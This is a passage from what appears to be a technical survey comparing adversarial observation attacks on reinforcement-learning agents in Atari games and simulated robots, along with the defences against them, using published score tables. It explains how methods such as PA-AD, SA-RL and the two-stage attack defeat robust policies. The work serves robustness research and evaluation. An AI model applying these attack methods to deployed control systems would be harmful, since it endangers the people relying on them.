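The ranking changes on Atari games. Sun and colleagues attacked seven DQN agents and six A2C agents and ran 1,000 episodes for each score. They trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps with ACKTR, a variant of actor-critic learning. The heuristics were MinBest, MinBest with Nesterov momentum, MinQ and MAD. MinQ does not apply to A2C agents, which have no action values, and Robust Sarsa does not apply to agents that choose from a list of actions. The table shows the most damaging heuristic for each victim.

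| Game | Victim | Budget | Clean return | Random noise | Best heuristic | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 (momentum) | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 (momentum) | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 (MinQ) | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 (MinBest, momentum) | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 (momentum) | 8,152 | 2,304 |
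| Alien | DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 (momentum) | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 26 (momentum) | 202 | 0 |
| Breakout | A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 74 (momentum) | 353 | 44 |
| Seaquest | A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 46 (MAD) | 1,752 | 4 |
| Pong | A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −11 (momentum) | 20 | −13 |
| Alien | A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 940 (momentum) | 1,661 | 507 |
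| Tutankham | A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 134 (momentum) | 260 | 71 |
| RoadRunner | A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 5,410 (momentum) | 36,550 | 2,773 |

Under SA-RL, all 13 victims scored within 10 percent of their scores under random noise. The best heuristic did far more damage in every game. Sun and colleagues conclude that SA-RL had not found a good attack in the training steps it had, which leaves open how it would do with many more.

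PA-AD produced the lowest average score in every comparison, but some of its leads were small. The DQN agent playing Seaquest averaged 2,304 points under PA-AD and 2,337 under MinBest with momentum. The difference of 33 is smaller than its standard error of about 38, so the two attacks effectively tied. PA-AD led by two points against the A2C agent playing Pong and by three against the Freeway agent. Its clearest advantages were on Boxing, RoadRunner and Alien.

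The size of the lead also depends on the budget. With a budget of zero, no attack changes the return, and with a large enough budget several attacks may reach the lowest possible score. PA-AD made the Pong agent lose every point with a budget of 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 PGD attack did the same to another Pong agent, but with a budget about 20 times as large. Sun and colleagues varied the budget and reported that PA-AD stayed ahead of the other attacks.

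The attack budgets were higher for the A2C agents than for the DQN agents in all five games tested with both. In Pong, PA-AD had two and a half times the budget against the A2C agent but only lowered its score to −13. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that DQN agents are usually easier to attack than A3C agents.

MinQ did less damage than plain MinBest on six of the seven DQN agents, although its objective is closer to the return. The agents' value estimates may be unreliable for actions they seldom take. A simpler explanation is that MinBest succeeds when any other action overtakes the preferred one, while MinQ pushes toward one particular action, which may be out of reach with such small budgets. The exception was RoadRunner, where the agent still averaged 5,765 points under MinQ, with a standard deviation of 12,331. This suggests that most games ended with very few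 points and some went almost normally. An attack with such uneven results could gain a lot from changing its target when the first choice fails.

Stronger heuristics could narrow PA-AD's lead. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports that a greedy attack, which tries to minimize the expected return without training in the environment, lowered Atari scores more than existing attack algorithms.

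### Why SA-RL learned so little from images

SA-RL starts with random changes, and on an image these have almost no effect. Suppose the victim's preference for its best action depends on $n$ pixels through a linear function in which every pixel has a weight of the same size $w$. A gradient step moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction and shifts the preference by $n\epsilon w$. If the attacker moves each pixel up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon w$. The ratio is

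$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon w}{n\,\epsilon w} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A random change to Hopper's 11 observation numbers has about 30 percent of the effect of the best change. The figure is 24 percent for the 17 numbers of Walker2d or HalfCheetah, 9 percent for Ant's 111, and 0.6 percent for the 28,224 in a stack of Atari frames. These figures are only a rough guide because real networks give some pixels more weight than others, but the measured scores follow the same order. Random noise reduced returns by about a third for Hopper and Walker2d, 23 percent for HalfCheetah, 7 percent for Ant, and less than 4 percent for 12 of the 13 Atari victims.

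Every change in a robot's observation changes its torques a little, which also changes the attacker's reward. A DQN agent, however, usually takes the same action after a small random change to its observation. In Pong, the DQN victim won by 21 points in practically every episode under random noise. An attacker that starts from such noise gets almost the same return whatever it tries, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

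Even when the returns do vary, the attacker has to work out which pixels were responsible. In the linear example, the correlation between one pixel's random change and the total effect is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Separating that pixel's contribution from the noise of the others takes at least on the order of $n$ trials, or about a hundred for Ant and tens of thousands for a stack of frames. The same trials give information about all the pixels at once, and a network can apply what it learns from one frame to similar ones. But the harmful direction for a pixel changes as the ball and the paddles move, and the game adds randomness to the returns.

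PA-AD avoids most of this, because its gradient step changes the victim's actions even when the director is untrained. The victim's scores therefore vary from the start, and the director only has to learn which action to aim for.

The two earlier Pong experiments support this explanation. Tretschk and colleagues trained a network that, like SA-RL, outputs a change for every pixel, and it learned to control the victim. It received gradients through the victim, so a large output alone doesn't prevent learning. Russo and Proutiere's one-pixel attacker succeeded without such gradients because it had only a few moves to choose from. Both attackers could make much larger changes than SA-RL could with a budget of 0.0002, which would also have made their early attempts more informative.

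### What the learned attackers' wins mean

SA-RL did more damage than the best heuristic on all four robots but on none of the 13 Atari victims. PA-AD left all 17 victims with a lower average reward than the best heuristic did, though the two nearly tied on Seaquest.

On the simulated robots, learned attacks therefore beat heuristic ones even when the attacker lacks the victim's gradients. On Hopper and Walker2d, they reduce the score somewhat further than Robust Sarsa does, and on HalfCheetah and Ant, they make the robot go the wrong way instead of stopping. On Atari, the only learned attack that beats the heuristics is PA-AD, which learns where to aim a gradient attack. SA-RL leaves the RoadRunner DQN agent with a return of 43,615, close to its clean score, so someone who tested with SA-RL alone might have called the agent robust. MinQ reduces the same agent's return to 5,765 without any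 practice episodes, and PA-AD reduces it to zero.

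## Comparisons on policies trained to be robust

The policies attacked in the previous comparisons were trained only to collect reward. Researchers have also trained policies to keep their return when an attacker alters their observations, and the choice of attack matters more when testing these. Several kinds of gradient attack can show that an undefended robot policy is fragile. If the same attacks do little harm to a defended one, the tester can't tell whether the defence is good or the attacks are poor.

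### Training a policy to change its actions less

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used the theorem behind MAD to build a defence, *SA-PPO* (SA stands for "state-adversarial"), which adds a penalty to PPO's loss. To compute the penalty, SA-PPO takes the highest value that MAD's objective can reach within the budget at each visited state, sums these values and multiplies the total by $\kappa/2$. This in effect trains the policy against MAD. SA-PPO either searches for the maximum with noisy gradient steps or uses a *convex relaxation*, which replaces the network's nonlinear functions with linear bounds. The relaxation gives an upper limit on MAD's objective that holds for every permitted observation.

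The weight $\kappa$ sets the tradeoff between reward and smoothness. With $\kappa = 1$, the Hopper policy's reward was only 1,436 even without an attack.

*SA-DQN* applies the same idea to agents that choose from a list of actions. For each state, its penalty is

$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*}\left[Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*)\right],\ -c\right\},$$

where $a^*$ is the preferred action at the true state. The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ under every permitted observation. The bounds from the relaxation can also *certify* an action, which means proving that no attack within the budget can change it.

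Zhang and colleagues first tested SA-PPO with random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, and a combination of the last two. The convex version scored at least 1,224 points on Hopper, 2,076 on Walker2d and 4,690 on Humanoid, while the undefended policies fell below 1,000 on all three. They tested the SA-DQN agents only with PGD, at a budget of 1/255. In Pong, the agent still won every point. Raising the iterations from 10 to 50 did not lower the convex version's scores in any game.

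Oikarinen and colleagues' defence, *RADIAL*, adds an "adversarial loss" to the usual loss. It passes the range of permitted pixel values through the network layer by layer to get a range for each output, then computes the adversarial loss from those ranges. According to Sun and colleagues, the RADIAL paper reported high scores in four Atari games at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, including more than 10,000 points in RoadRunner at the larger budget.

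### Training a policy under attack

Pattanaik and colleagues took a more direct approach and trained the victim on observations perturbed by their own critic attack. Zhang and colleagues note that the original evaluation mainly measured whether the policies could cope with changed physics, and included only limited tests with fairly weak observation attacks.

Later attempts to reproduce this defence gave very different results. Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps in their 2020 experiments, and the resulting Hopper policy earned 174 points even without an attack. Their 2021 version earned 2,755 points.

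*ATLA* (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the same 2021 paper, replaces the critic attack with SA-RL. It holds the attacker fixed for one PPO update of the victim, using the false observations the victim received, then holds the victim fixed for one update of the attacker. This alternation continues for five million steps on three of the robots and ten million on Ant.

A victim facing a fixed attacker never sees the true state, so it can benefit from remembering earlier observations, as the victim did in the grid example. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained *recurrent* policies, whose networks carry memory between steps. Their strongest version combines ATLA, a recurrent network and a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's. Its lowest returns under the six attacks they tried were 1,772 on Hopper, 3,239 on Walker2d, 4,806 on HalfCheetah and 3,765 on Ant. Sun and colleagues'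 *PA-ATLA* follows the same procedure with PA-AD as the attacker.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, tried to get the benefit of a planning attacker without training one. The four authors are the same people who built PA-AD. Their method, *WocaR-RL* (worst-case-aware robust RL), learns a second value function from the victim's ordinary experience:

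$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(s')$ is the set of actions the policy would take under some permitted observation of $s'$, and convex relaxation gives a slightly larger set that contains it. The minimum applies at every later step, so the estimate accounts for continued interference. In the two-state example where the greedy robustness score was 5, this recursion gives the correct worst case of 0.

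WocaR-RL then trains the policy to choose actions that are good under both value functions. It also adds a smoothness penalty, which gives more weight to states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. This weighting resembles Lin and colleagues' timing rule, but here it determines which states to protect.

Liang and colleagues report that WocaR earned about 20 percent more reward than PA-ATLA on Walker2d under the strongest attack, with about half the training steps. The PA-ATLA walker hopped on one leg, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting to its attacker, while the WocaR walker lowered its body. During training, WocaR's worst-case value estimate rose and fell with the return under PA-AD, but on a different scale, so a tester would still need an attack to measure how much reward the policy loses.

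### Scores on the four robots

Sun and colleagues attacked SA-PPO, their own PA-ATLA, and the strongest version of ATLA with the usual budgets, and averaged each score over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Victim | Clean return | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
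| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
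| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

A learned attacker did the most damage in all twelve rows. PA-AD was the stronger of the two in eleven of them.

The Ant policy trained with SA-PPO shows how much a test result can depend on the attack. Under MAD, its return was higher than without an attack. Robust Sarsa lowered its return by about a fifth and SA-RL by about two fifths. Under PA-AD, which had the same budget as MAD, its return was negative.

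MAD is unsurprisingly weak here, since SA-PPO penalizes the same changes in action that MAD searches for. An attack can change a smooth policy's torques only slightly at each step, so it may need many small pushes in a consistent direction to make the robot fall. That favours attacks that plan ahead, but SA-RL also plans, and the policy scored 3,807 points more under SA-RL than under PA-AD. Random noise did not lower this Ant policy's score (4,986), so SA-RL may have had little to learn from at the start of training, as in the Atari games.

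On Walker2d, PA-AD removed most of SA-PPO's apparent benefit. Under attack, the SA-PPO policy scored 1,042 points, only 238 more than the undefended one. SA-PPO worked better on HalfCheetah, where its policy scored 2,512 points under attack while the undefended robot ran backwards. But its clean return there was only about half that of the undefended policy, so the attack had less return to remove.

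ATLA and PA-ATLA each outscored the other against the kind of attacker it had trained with. On all four robots, ATLA scored 71 to 243 points higher than PA-ATLA under SA-RL, and PA-ATLA scored 1,024 to 2,766 points higher than ATLA under PA-AD. SA-RL was a stronger attack than PA-AD against only one victim, the PA-ATLA hopper. A learned attacker can therefore overstate a defence's robustness if the defence trained against the same kind of attacker, just as MAD overstates the robustness of SA-PPO.

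### Policies that looked safer than they were

Zhang and colleagues' full results include cases where a weak attack ranked policies incorrectly, so testing with a weak attack may not be useful even for comparing policies.

Under Robust Sarsa, the Hopper policy trained on critic attacks scored 1,219, against 794 for plain PPO. Under SA-RL it scored 291, against 636 for plain PPO. The scores varied little between episodes, so chance in the test episodes can't explain the reversal. The ranking also reversed on Walker2d, where the critic-trained policy scored 1,713 against plain PPO's 1,336 under Robust Sarsa, but 733 against 1,086 under SA-RL, although those scores varied a great deal. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the critic-trained policies outscored plain PPO under both attacks.

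The critic attack did not reveal a weakness in the critic-trained policies. It lowered the Hopper policy's return by less than 3 percent and did not lower the returns of the other three.

Testing only with Robust Sarsa would also have overstated how robust memory alone makes a policy. Under that attack, an undefended recurrent HalfCheetah policy kept a return of 2,899, about six times that of the ordinary undefended network. Under SA-RL, the recurrent policy ran backwards with a return of −886, slightly worse than the ordinary network's −660.

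The standard deviation of the recurrent policy's scores was 2,006 under Robust Sarsa and 30 under SA-RL. Robust Sarsa apparently stopped or slowed the robot in some episodes and left it running in others, while SA-RL turned it around almost every time.

Training against a learned attacker does not rule out such mistakes. Sun and colleagues also trained ATLA on Walker2d for only two million steps. The resulting policy scored 2,405 points under Robust Sarsa, compared with 1,336 for plain PPO, but under PA-AD it scored 516, compared with 804 for plain PPO.

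These comparisons show that Robust Sarsa, the strongest heuristic tested on these robots, can rank two defences wrongly. All of them involve only one policy of each kind, so we can't tell from them how often a heuristic would do this.

### Is the gap larger on robust policies?

Learned attackers may have a larger advantage on robust policies, because the defences remove the weaknesses that are easiest to find. As a rough check, the table below uses published scores to give the lowest score under any heuristic minus the lowest score under a learned attacker. A positive number means the learned attacker did more damage. "ATLA" again means the strongest version.

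| Robot | Plain PPO, SA-RL only | SA-PPO, SA-RL only | ATLA, SA-RL only | Plain PPO, with PA-AD | SA-PPO, with PA-AD | ATLA, with PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 158 | 54 | 301 | 634 | 274 | 841 |
| Walker2d | 250 | 760 | −424 | 532 | 2,626 | 2,015 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,149 | 255 | −252 | 1,149 | 771 | 2,230 |
| Ant | 1,140 | 901 | 371 | 2,848 | 4,708 | 3,916 |

When SA-RL is the only learned attacker, the results mostly contradict the expectation. The gap is larger than plain PPO's only on Walker2d for SA-PPO and only on Hopper for ATLA. When PA-AD is also included, the gap is larger than plain PPO's on Walker2d and Ant for SA-PPO, and on all four robots for ATLA.

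(The best heuristic against the ATLA hopper was the critic attack, which left 2,073 points. Sun and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison. Using Robust Sarsa's 2,244 instead would widen that gap to 1,012.)

Even the Walker2d result for SA-RL is doubtful. The 2020 paper lists an SA-PPO policy with the same clean return after rounding (4,487, with a standard deviation of 61), but reports that Robust Sarsa lowered it to 2,168, not 3,808. If that was the same policy, Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL, which lowered the return to 2,908, and the SA-RL gap would not be larger for SA-PPO on any robot.

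The two papers also report different scores under random noise, 4,475 in 2020 and 4,867 in 2021. The scores varied too little across fifty episodes for this difference to be chance, so either the policy or the test conditions must have changed. The result with PA-AD holds either way, because with the 2020 score for Robust Sarsa the gap would still be 1,126 points, about twice the gap for plain PPO.

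Subtracting scores also has the drawback that the largest possible difference depends on how much return the weaker attack leaves. Robust Sarsa had already reduced the undefended hopper to 794 points, and a hopper that falls at once earns about zero, so no later attack could have led by much more than 794. Defended policies have more return left to lose, so the differences can be larger. A fairer measure is the share of the known damage that a heuristic would have revealed, so the next table divides the largest loss under any heuristic by the largest loss under any attack.

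| Robot | Plain PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79% | 90% | 59% |
| Walker2d | 85% | 24% | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | 85% | 31% | 38% |
| Ant | 66% | 16% | 24% |

On undefended policies, the best heuristic did at least two thirds of the known damage, after rounding. It did less than that on seven of the eight robust policies, all except Hopper with SA-PPO, and less than two fifths on six of them. Using the 2020 score for Walker2d with SA-PPO would raise the share to 67 percent, still below the 85 percent for plain PPO.

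Part of this difference may come from the order in which the methods were invented. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues chose the $\kappa$ that gave the best median result under their own suite of attacks, which did not include PA-AD. A defence tuned on one set of attacks tends to do well against that set. A new heuristic might also have exposed weaknesses that the old ones missed, so we can't conclude from the table that the whole difference is due to learning.

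The PA-ATLA results clarify this a little, because this defence did train against PA-AD. Its gaps are 1,473 on Hopper, 1,718 on Walker2d, 1,386 on HalfCheetah and 1,138 on Ant. They are larger than plain PPO's on every robot except Ant, so unfamiliarity with PA-AD can't be the whole explanation either.

### When Robust Sarsa beats SA-RL

Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of policy on each of the four robots. Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL to 5 of these 28 victims:

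| Victim | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, recurrent, undefended | 1,259 | 1,523 |
| Walker2d, recurrent, ATLA | 3,219 | 3,463 |
| Walker2d, recurrent, ATLA with smoothness penalty | 3,239 | 3,663 |
| HalfCheetah, feedforward, ATLA | 2,170 | 2,709 |
| HalfCheetah, recurrent, ATLA with smoothness penalty | 4,806 | 5,058 |

Only the third difference is more than twice its standard error. Still, SA-RL lost despite its larger number of trained attackers.

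Four of the five victims were trained with ATLA, so they had already been trained against SA-RL-style attackers but not against Robust Sarsa. This explanation does not cover the fifth, an undefended recurrent walker, where the difference may well be due to chance.

PA-AD later lowered the scores of the smoothness-penalized Walker2d and HalfCheetah policies to 1,224 and 2,576. So although Robust Sarsa had beaten SA-RL on these two policies, it had not come close to the worst case. A tester without PA-AD would have done best to run both Robust Sarsa and SA-RL and keep the lower score.

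### Atari agents and certified actions

The evidence from Atari is more mixed. Sun and colleagues attacked published SA-DQN and RADIAL agents in RoadRunner and BankHeist. Every attack, including the heuristic ones, used 30 gradient steps.

| Game | Victim | Budget | Clean return | Best heuristic | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 1/255 | 46,440 | 40,422 (MinBest) | 38,652 |
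| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | 39,102 | 40,572 (MinQ) | 38,214 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 39,102 | 9,808 (MinBest) | 1,366 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-A3C | 3/255 | 30,854 | 29,936 (momentum) | 29,768 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,233 (momentum) | 1,237 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | 1,060 | 988 (momentum) | 999 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 1,060 | 460 (momentum) | 397 |
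| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 3/255 | 847 | 644 (MinBest) | 620 |

PA-AD clearly leads in only one row, RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner at the larger budget. In the other rows, the difference from the best heuristic is less than twice its standard error. Sun and colleagues also tested the two RADIAL-A3C agents at 1/255, and no attack had a noticeable effect.

In the one clear case, though, the agent failed badly, keeping 1,366 points under attack when its original tests had suggested more than 10,000. The other attacks on the same agent gave strange results. Random noise lowered its score to 23,766, but it scored 35,598 under MinBest with momentum and 39,866 under MinQ. A gradient attack that does less harm than noise has probably followed a poor gradient or aimed at the wrong action. The choice of heuristic alone changed this agent's score by 30,000 points.

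No attack changed SA-DQN's score in BankHeist because few of its actions could be changed. At a budget of 1/255, the bounds certify over 98 percent of them, so an attacker could alter the action at fewer than one step in fifty. In Pong and Freeway, the bounds certify every action in the tested episodes, so neither a learned nor a heuristic attack could lower the score there. In RoadRunner, they certify over 47 percent of actions, and PA-AD lowered the average score by about a sixth.

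An action without a certificate may still be safe, because the bounds can be too loose to prove it. Zhang and colleagues trained another version of SA-DQN with gradient search instead of the relaxation. The program could not certify any of this agent's actions in Pong, yet the agent won every point under PGD.

A certificate also holds only up to its budget. Liang and colleagues tested robust DQN agents at 3/255, three times the budget in the original SA-DQN tests:

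| Game | Victim | Clean return | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

PA-AD was the strongest attack on all six agents. On undefended DQN agents at the same budget, PGD was the strongest. Those agents scored −21 in Pong and 0 in BankHeist under PGD, compared with −19 and 102 under PA-AD. A tester who chose an attack based on its results against undefended agents would have picked PGD, which barely affects the robust ones.

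One possible reason is that a budget of 3/255 lets almost any attack change an undefended agent's action at almost every step, so planning adds little. If an attacker can change only some of a robust agent's actions, its choice of which actions to change, and to what, matters more.

PGD's weakness on the robust agents is suspicious. According to Sun and colleagues, the PGD attack in the earlier robustness papers optimizes the same objective as MinBest. PGD's ten steps should therefore do at least as much damage as MinBest's single step, but here PGD did less damage to every robust agent. Liang and colleagues also list the same PGD result for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN in BankHeist (1,176 with a standard deviation of 63), which may be a copying error. A better-tuned heuristic might have narrowed PA-AD's lead.

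Sun and colleagues point out that the SA-DQN and RADIAL papers made the games easier to defend. Their agents receive a single frame instead of four, and SA-DQN chooses among at most six actions. Sun and colleagues therefore trained A2C agents on the standard version of BankHeist with several defences. These are the scores at 3/255:

| Training | Clean return | MinBest | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
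| On MinBest attacks | 948 | 813 | 829 | 843 | 521 |
| On MAD attacks | 743 | 638 | 694 | 686 | 403 |
| Smoothness penalty (SA-A2C) | 1,029 | 786 | 923 | 972 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 842 | 967 | 976 | 757 |

PA-AD did the most damage to every agent, but here its lead shrank as the defences improved. The lead was 413 points against an undefended agent, 292 against one trained on MinBest attacks and 85 against one trained with PA-ATLA. SA-RL, a learned attack that doesn't use the victim's gradients, did less damage than MinBest to every agent.

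The table contains another reversal. The agent trained on MinBest attacks looks more robust than the one with the smoothness penalty when both are attacked with MinBest (813 against 786), but it is clearly less robust when both are attacked with PA-AD (521 against 644).

### A driving defence tested with one gradient step

Some later defences were tested much less stringently. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) protected a DQN agent that drives on a simulated motorway. They left the policy unchanged and passed each observation, a set of 25 numbers, through three filters. One adds random noise, one reconstructs the observation with a network trained on clean data, and one keeps only the main patterns of variation. The agent receives the average of the three outputs.

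The only attack was the fast gradient sign method. It lowered the mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised the collision rate from 3 to 50 percent. With all three filters, the agent earned 18.38 and collided in 9 percent of episodes. In a simpler scenario, where cars merge onto the motorway, the filters raised the reward from 2.90 to 11.49, close to the 11.93 earned without an attack.

In the published algorithm, the attacker computes its gradient through the policy alone, ignoring the filters. Mohan and colleagues therefore measured how well the filters remove a disturbance designed for the policy without filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include the reconstruction network and the pattern filter in the gradient and average over the random noise. SA-RL could attack the filters and the policy as a single victim, without access to the internals of either.

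## Attacks that mix gradients with learning: which ingredient does the damage

PA-AD plans over the whole episode, unlike MAD, and uses the victim's gradients, unlike SA-RL. Its wins therefore don't show whether an attacker has to be trained against the victim, or whether a gradient attack would do as well if it had a long-term goal. Several other attacks also combine gradients with learning, but they divide the work differently:

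| Attack | What the attacker learns | Does it practise on the victim? | What the gradient search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | The whole change to the observation | Yes | Nothing |
| PA-AD | Where to push the victim's action | Yes | Finds an observation that pushes it there |
| Two-stage attack | A harmful policy | No | Finds an observation that makes the victim copy it |
| Antagonist attack | When to attack and which action to aim for | Yes | Finds an observation that triggers the action |
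| STAR, AGMR | Which observed numbers to change most | Yes | Sets the direction of every change |

### A harmful policy as the target

The *two-stage attack* comes from *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker first trains an ordinary agent in the victim's environment with the reward reversed. This agent sees the true state and controls the robot directly, so it learns a policy $\pi^-$ that earns as little as possible. The attacker then shows the victim observations that make it imitate $\pi^-$, using projected gradient descent at each step to solve

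$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\ \|\ \pi^-(\cdot \mid s)\right).$$

The gradient baseline of Tretschk and colleagues worked in much the same way, with a different goal.

The harmful policy takes the whole episode into account, but it is trained without the victim, so the attacker never learns which harmful actions it can trigger within the budget. MinQ and Robust Sarsa value each action as if the attack were about to stop, which the paper calls a pessimistic assumption. The two-stage attack optimistically assumes that the victim will behave almost as badly as $\pi^-$ from then on.

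Either assumption can be wrong. In the earlier two-state example, the harmful policy picks A in state 1 and B in state 2. Pushing the victim toward those choices is the most damaging attack at the original budget, but MinQ does more damage if the attacker can barely shift the victim's action probabilities in state 2.

The paper proves that the two-stage attack beats any given weaker attack if the victim's action probabilities are close enough, in relative terms, to the harmful policy's for every action in every state. This condition is rarely useful for the robots because their policies add normally distributed noise, and the ratio between two normal densities with the same spread but different averages grows without limit in the tails.

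The experiments are more informative. The team trained five harmful policies per robot, used the one with the median result, and attacked PPO victims released with the SA-RL paper. Each score is an average over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Budget | Clean return | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 1,869 | 2,808 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 902 | 1,299 | 880 | −30 |
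| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | 1,799 | 339 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | 1,648 | 413 | −493 | −841 |

The two-stage attack beat the learned attacker on three of the four robots and lost on HalfCheetah. It also lowered scores by 900 to 2,500 points more than MAD, which also uses gradients to search for observations but optimizes only for a change in the action. Most of that difference probably comes from what each attack optimizes for.

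The Walker2d budget was three times the usual 0.05. The paper interprets the negative score as backward movement, but a walker that moved backwards for a whole episode would score far below −30. It more likely fell backwards within a second, and in nearly the same way each time, since the standard deviation was only 7.

Two of the baselines look weak. Robust Sarsa left the hopper with 2,808 points, about as many as random noise did, but the SA-RL paper reports 794 at almost the same budget. That paper also reports −872 for SA-RL on Ant, slightly lower than the −841 from the two-stage attack. The two-stage attack's win on Ant may therefore depend on how well the team trained the SA-RL attacker.

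PA-AD was not among the baselines, but Sun and colleagues published scores for it on three robots, against what appear to be the same victims and at the same or nearly the same budgets. Under PA-AD, the victims scored 160 on Hopper, −356 on HalfCheetah and −2,580 on Ant. A plan made without the victim worked about as well as one learned by practising on it for Hopper and HalfCheetah, but far worse for Ant. One possible reason is that an ant trained on its own finds a harmful gait that small changes to the observation cannot make the victim copy. PA-AD's director receives rewards based on what the victim actually does, so it can learn to avoid unreachable targets.

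### The same search with different targets

The Atari experiments in the same paper separate the objective from the search method. The team ran several objectives with both a single fast gradient step and ten steps of projected gradient descent, under a limit on the total change to the image. These are the average scores of the DQN victims over five episodes:

| Objective | Gradient steps | Qbert | Pong | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
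|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 9,402 | 20.5 | 509 | 2,252 |
| MinQ | 1 | 193 | −19.0 | 101 | 134 |
| MinQ | 10 | 158 | −19.7 | 96 | 150 |
| MinBest | 1 | 275 | −20.6 | 80 | 189 |
| MinBest | 10 | 210 | −21.0 | 172 | 211 |
| Two-stage | 1 | 194 | −21.0 | 47 | 308 |
| Two-stage | 10 | 14 | −21.0 | 0 | 7 |

With one gradient step, the long-term target had no consistent advantage. It tied with MinQ on Qbert and did less damage than either heuristic on BeamRider. With ten steps, it was the strongest attack on three games and tied with MinBest on Pong. The extra steps did little to help MinQ and MinBest, and sometimes made them weaker.

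The two-stage attack tries to make the victim take a particular action, and a single gradient step may not be enough. The pattern is less clear for other victims. An A2C agent playing Qbert scored 47 points when the attack used one gradient step and 301 when it used ten.

At these budgets, the simpler objectives already removed most of the score. MinQ removed 98 percent of the DQN agent's score in Qbert and 94 percent in BeamRider, so planning could remove only the last few percent. It could remove more in Space Invaders, where the best heuristic left 16 percent. The team did not run learned attackers on Atari because it considered them too inefficient, so the two-stage attack's advantage over them is untested in these games.

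### Attacking safety with critics

Changing the objective can matter a great deal even when the attacker does no long-term planning. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on *safe reinforcement learning*, in which an agent receives a separate *cost* for breaking safety rules and must maximize its reward while keeping its expected cost below a threshold.

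Liu and colleagues defined two attacks using value networks, or critics, for the reward and the cost. The *maximum-cost attack* looks for an observation that triggers actions with a high expected cost. The *maximum-reward attack* does the same for reward:

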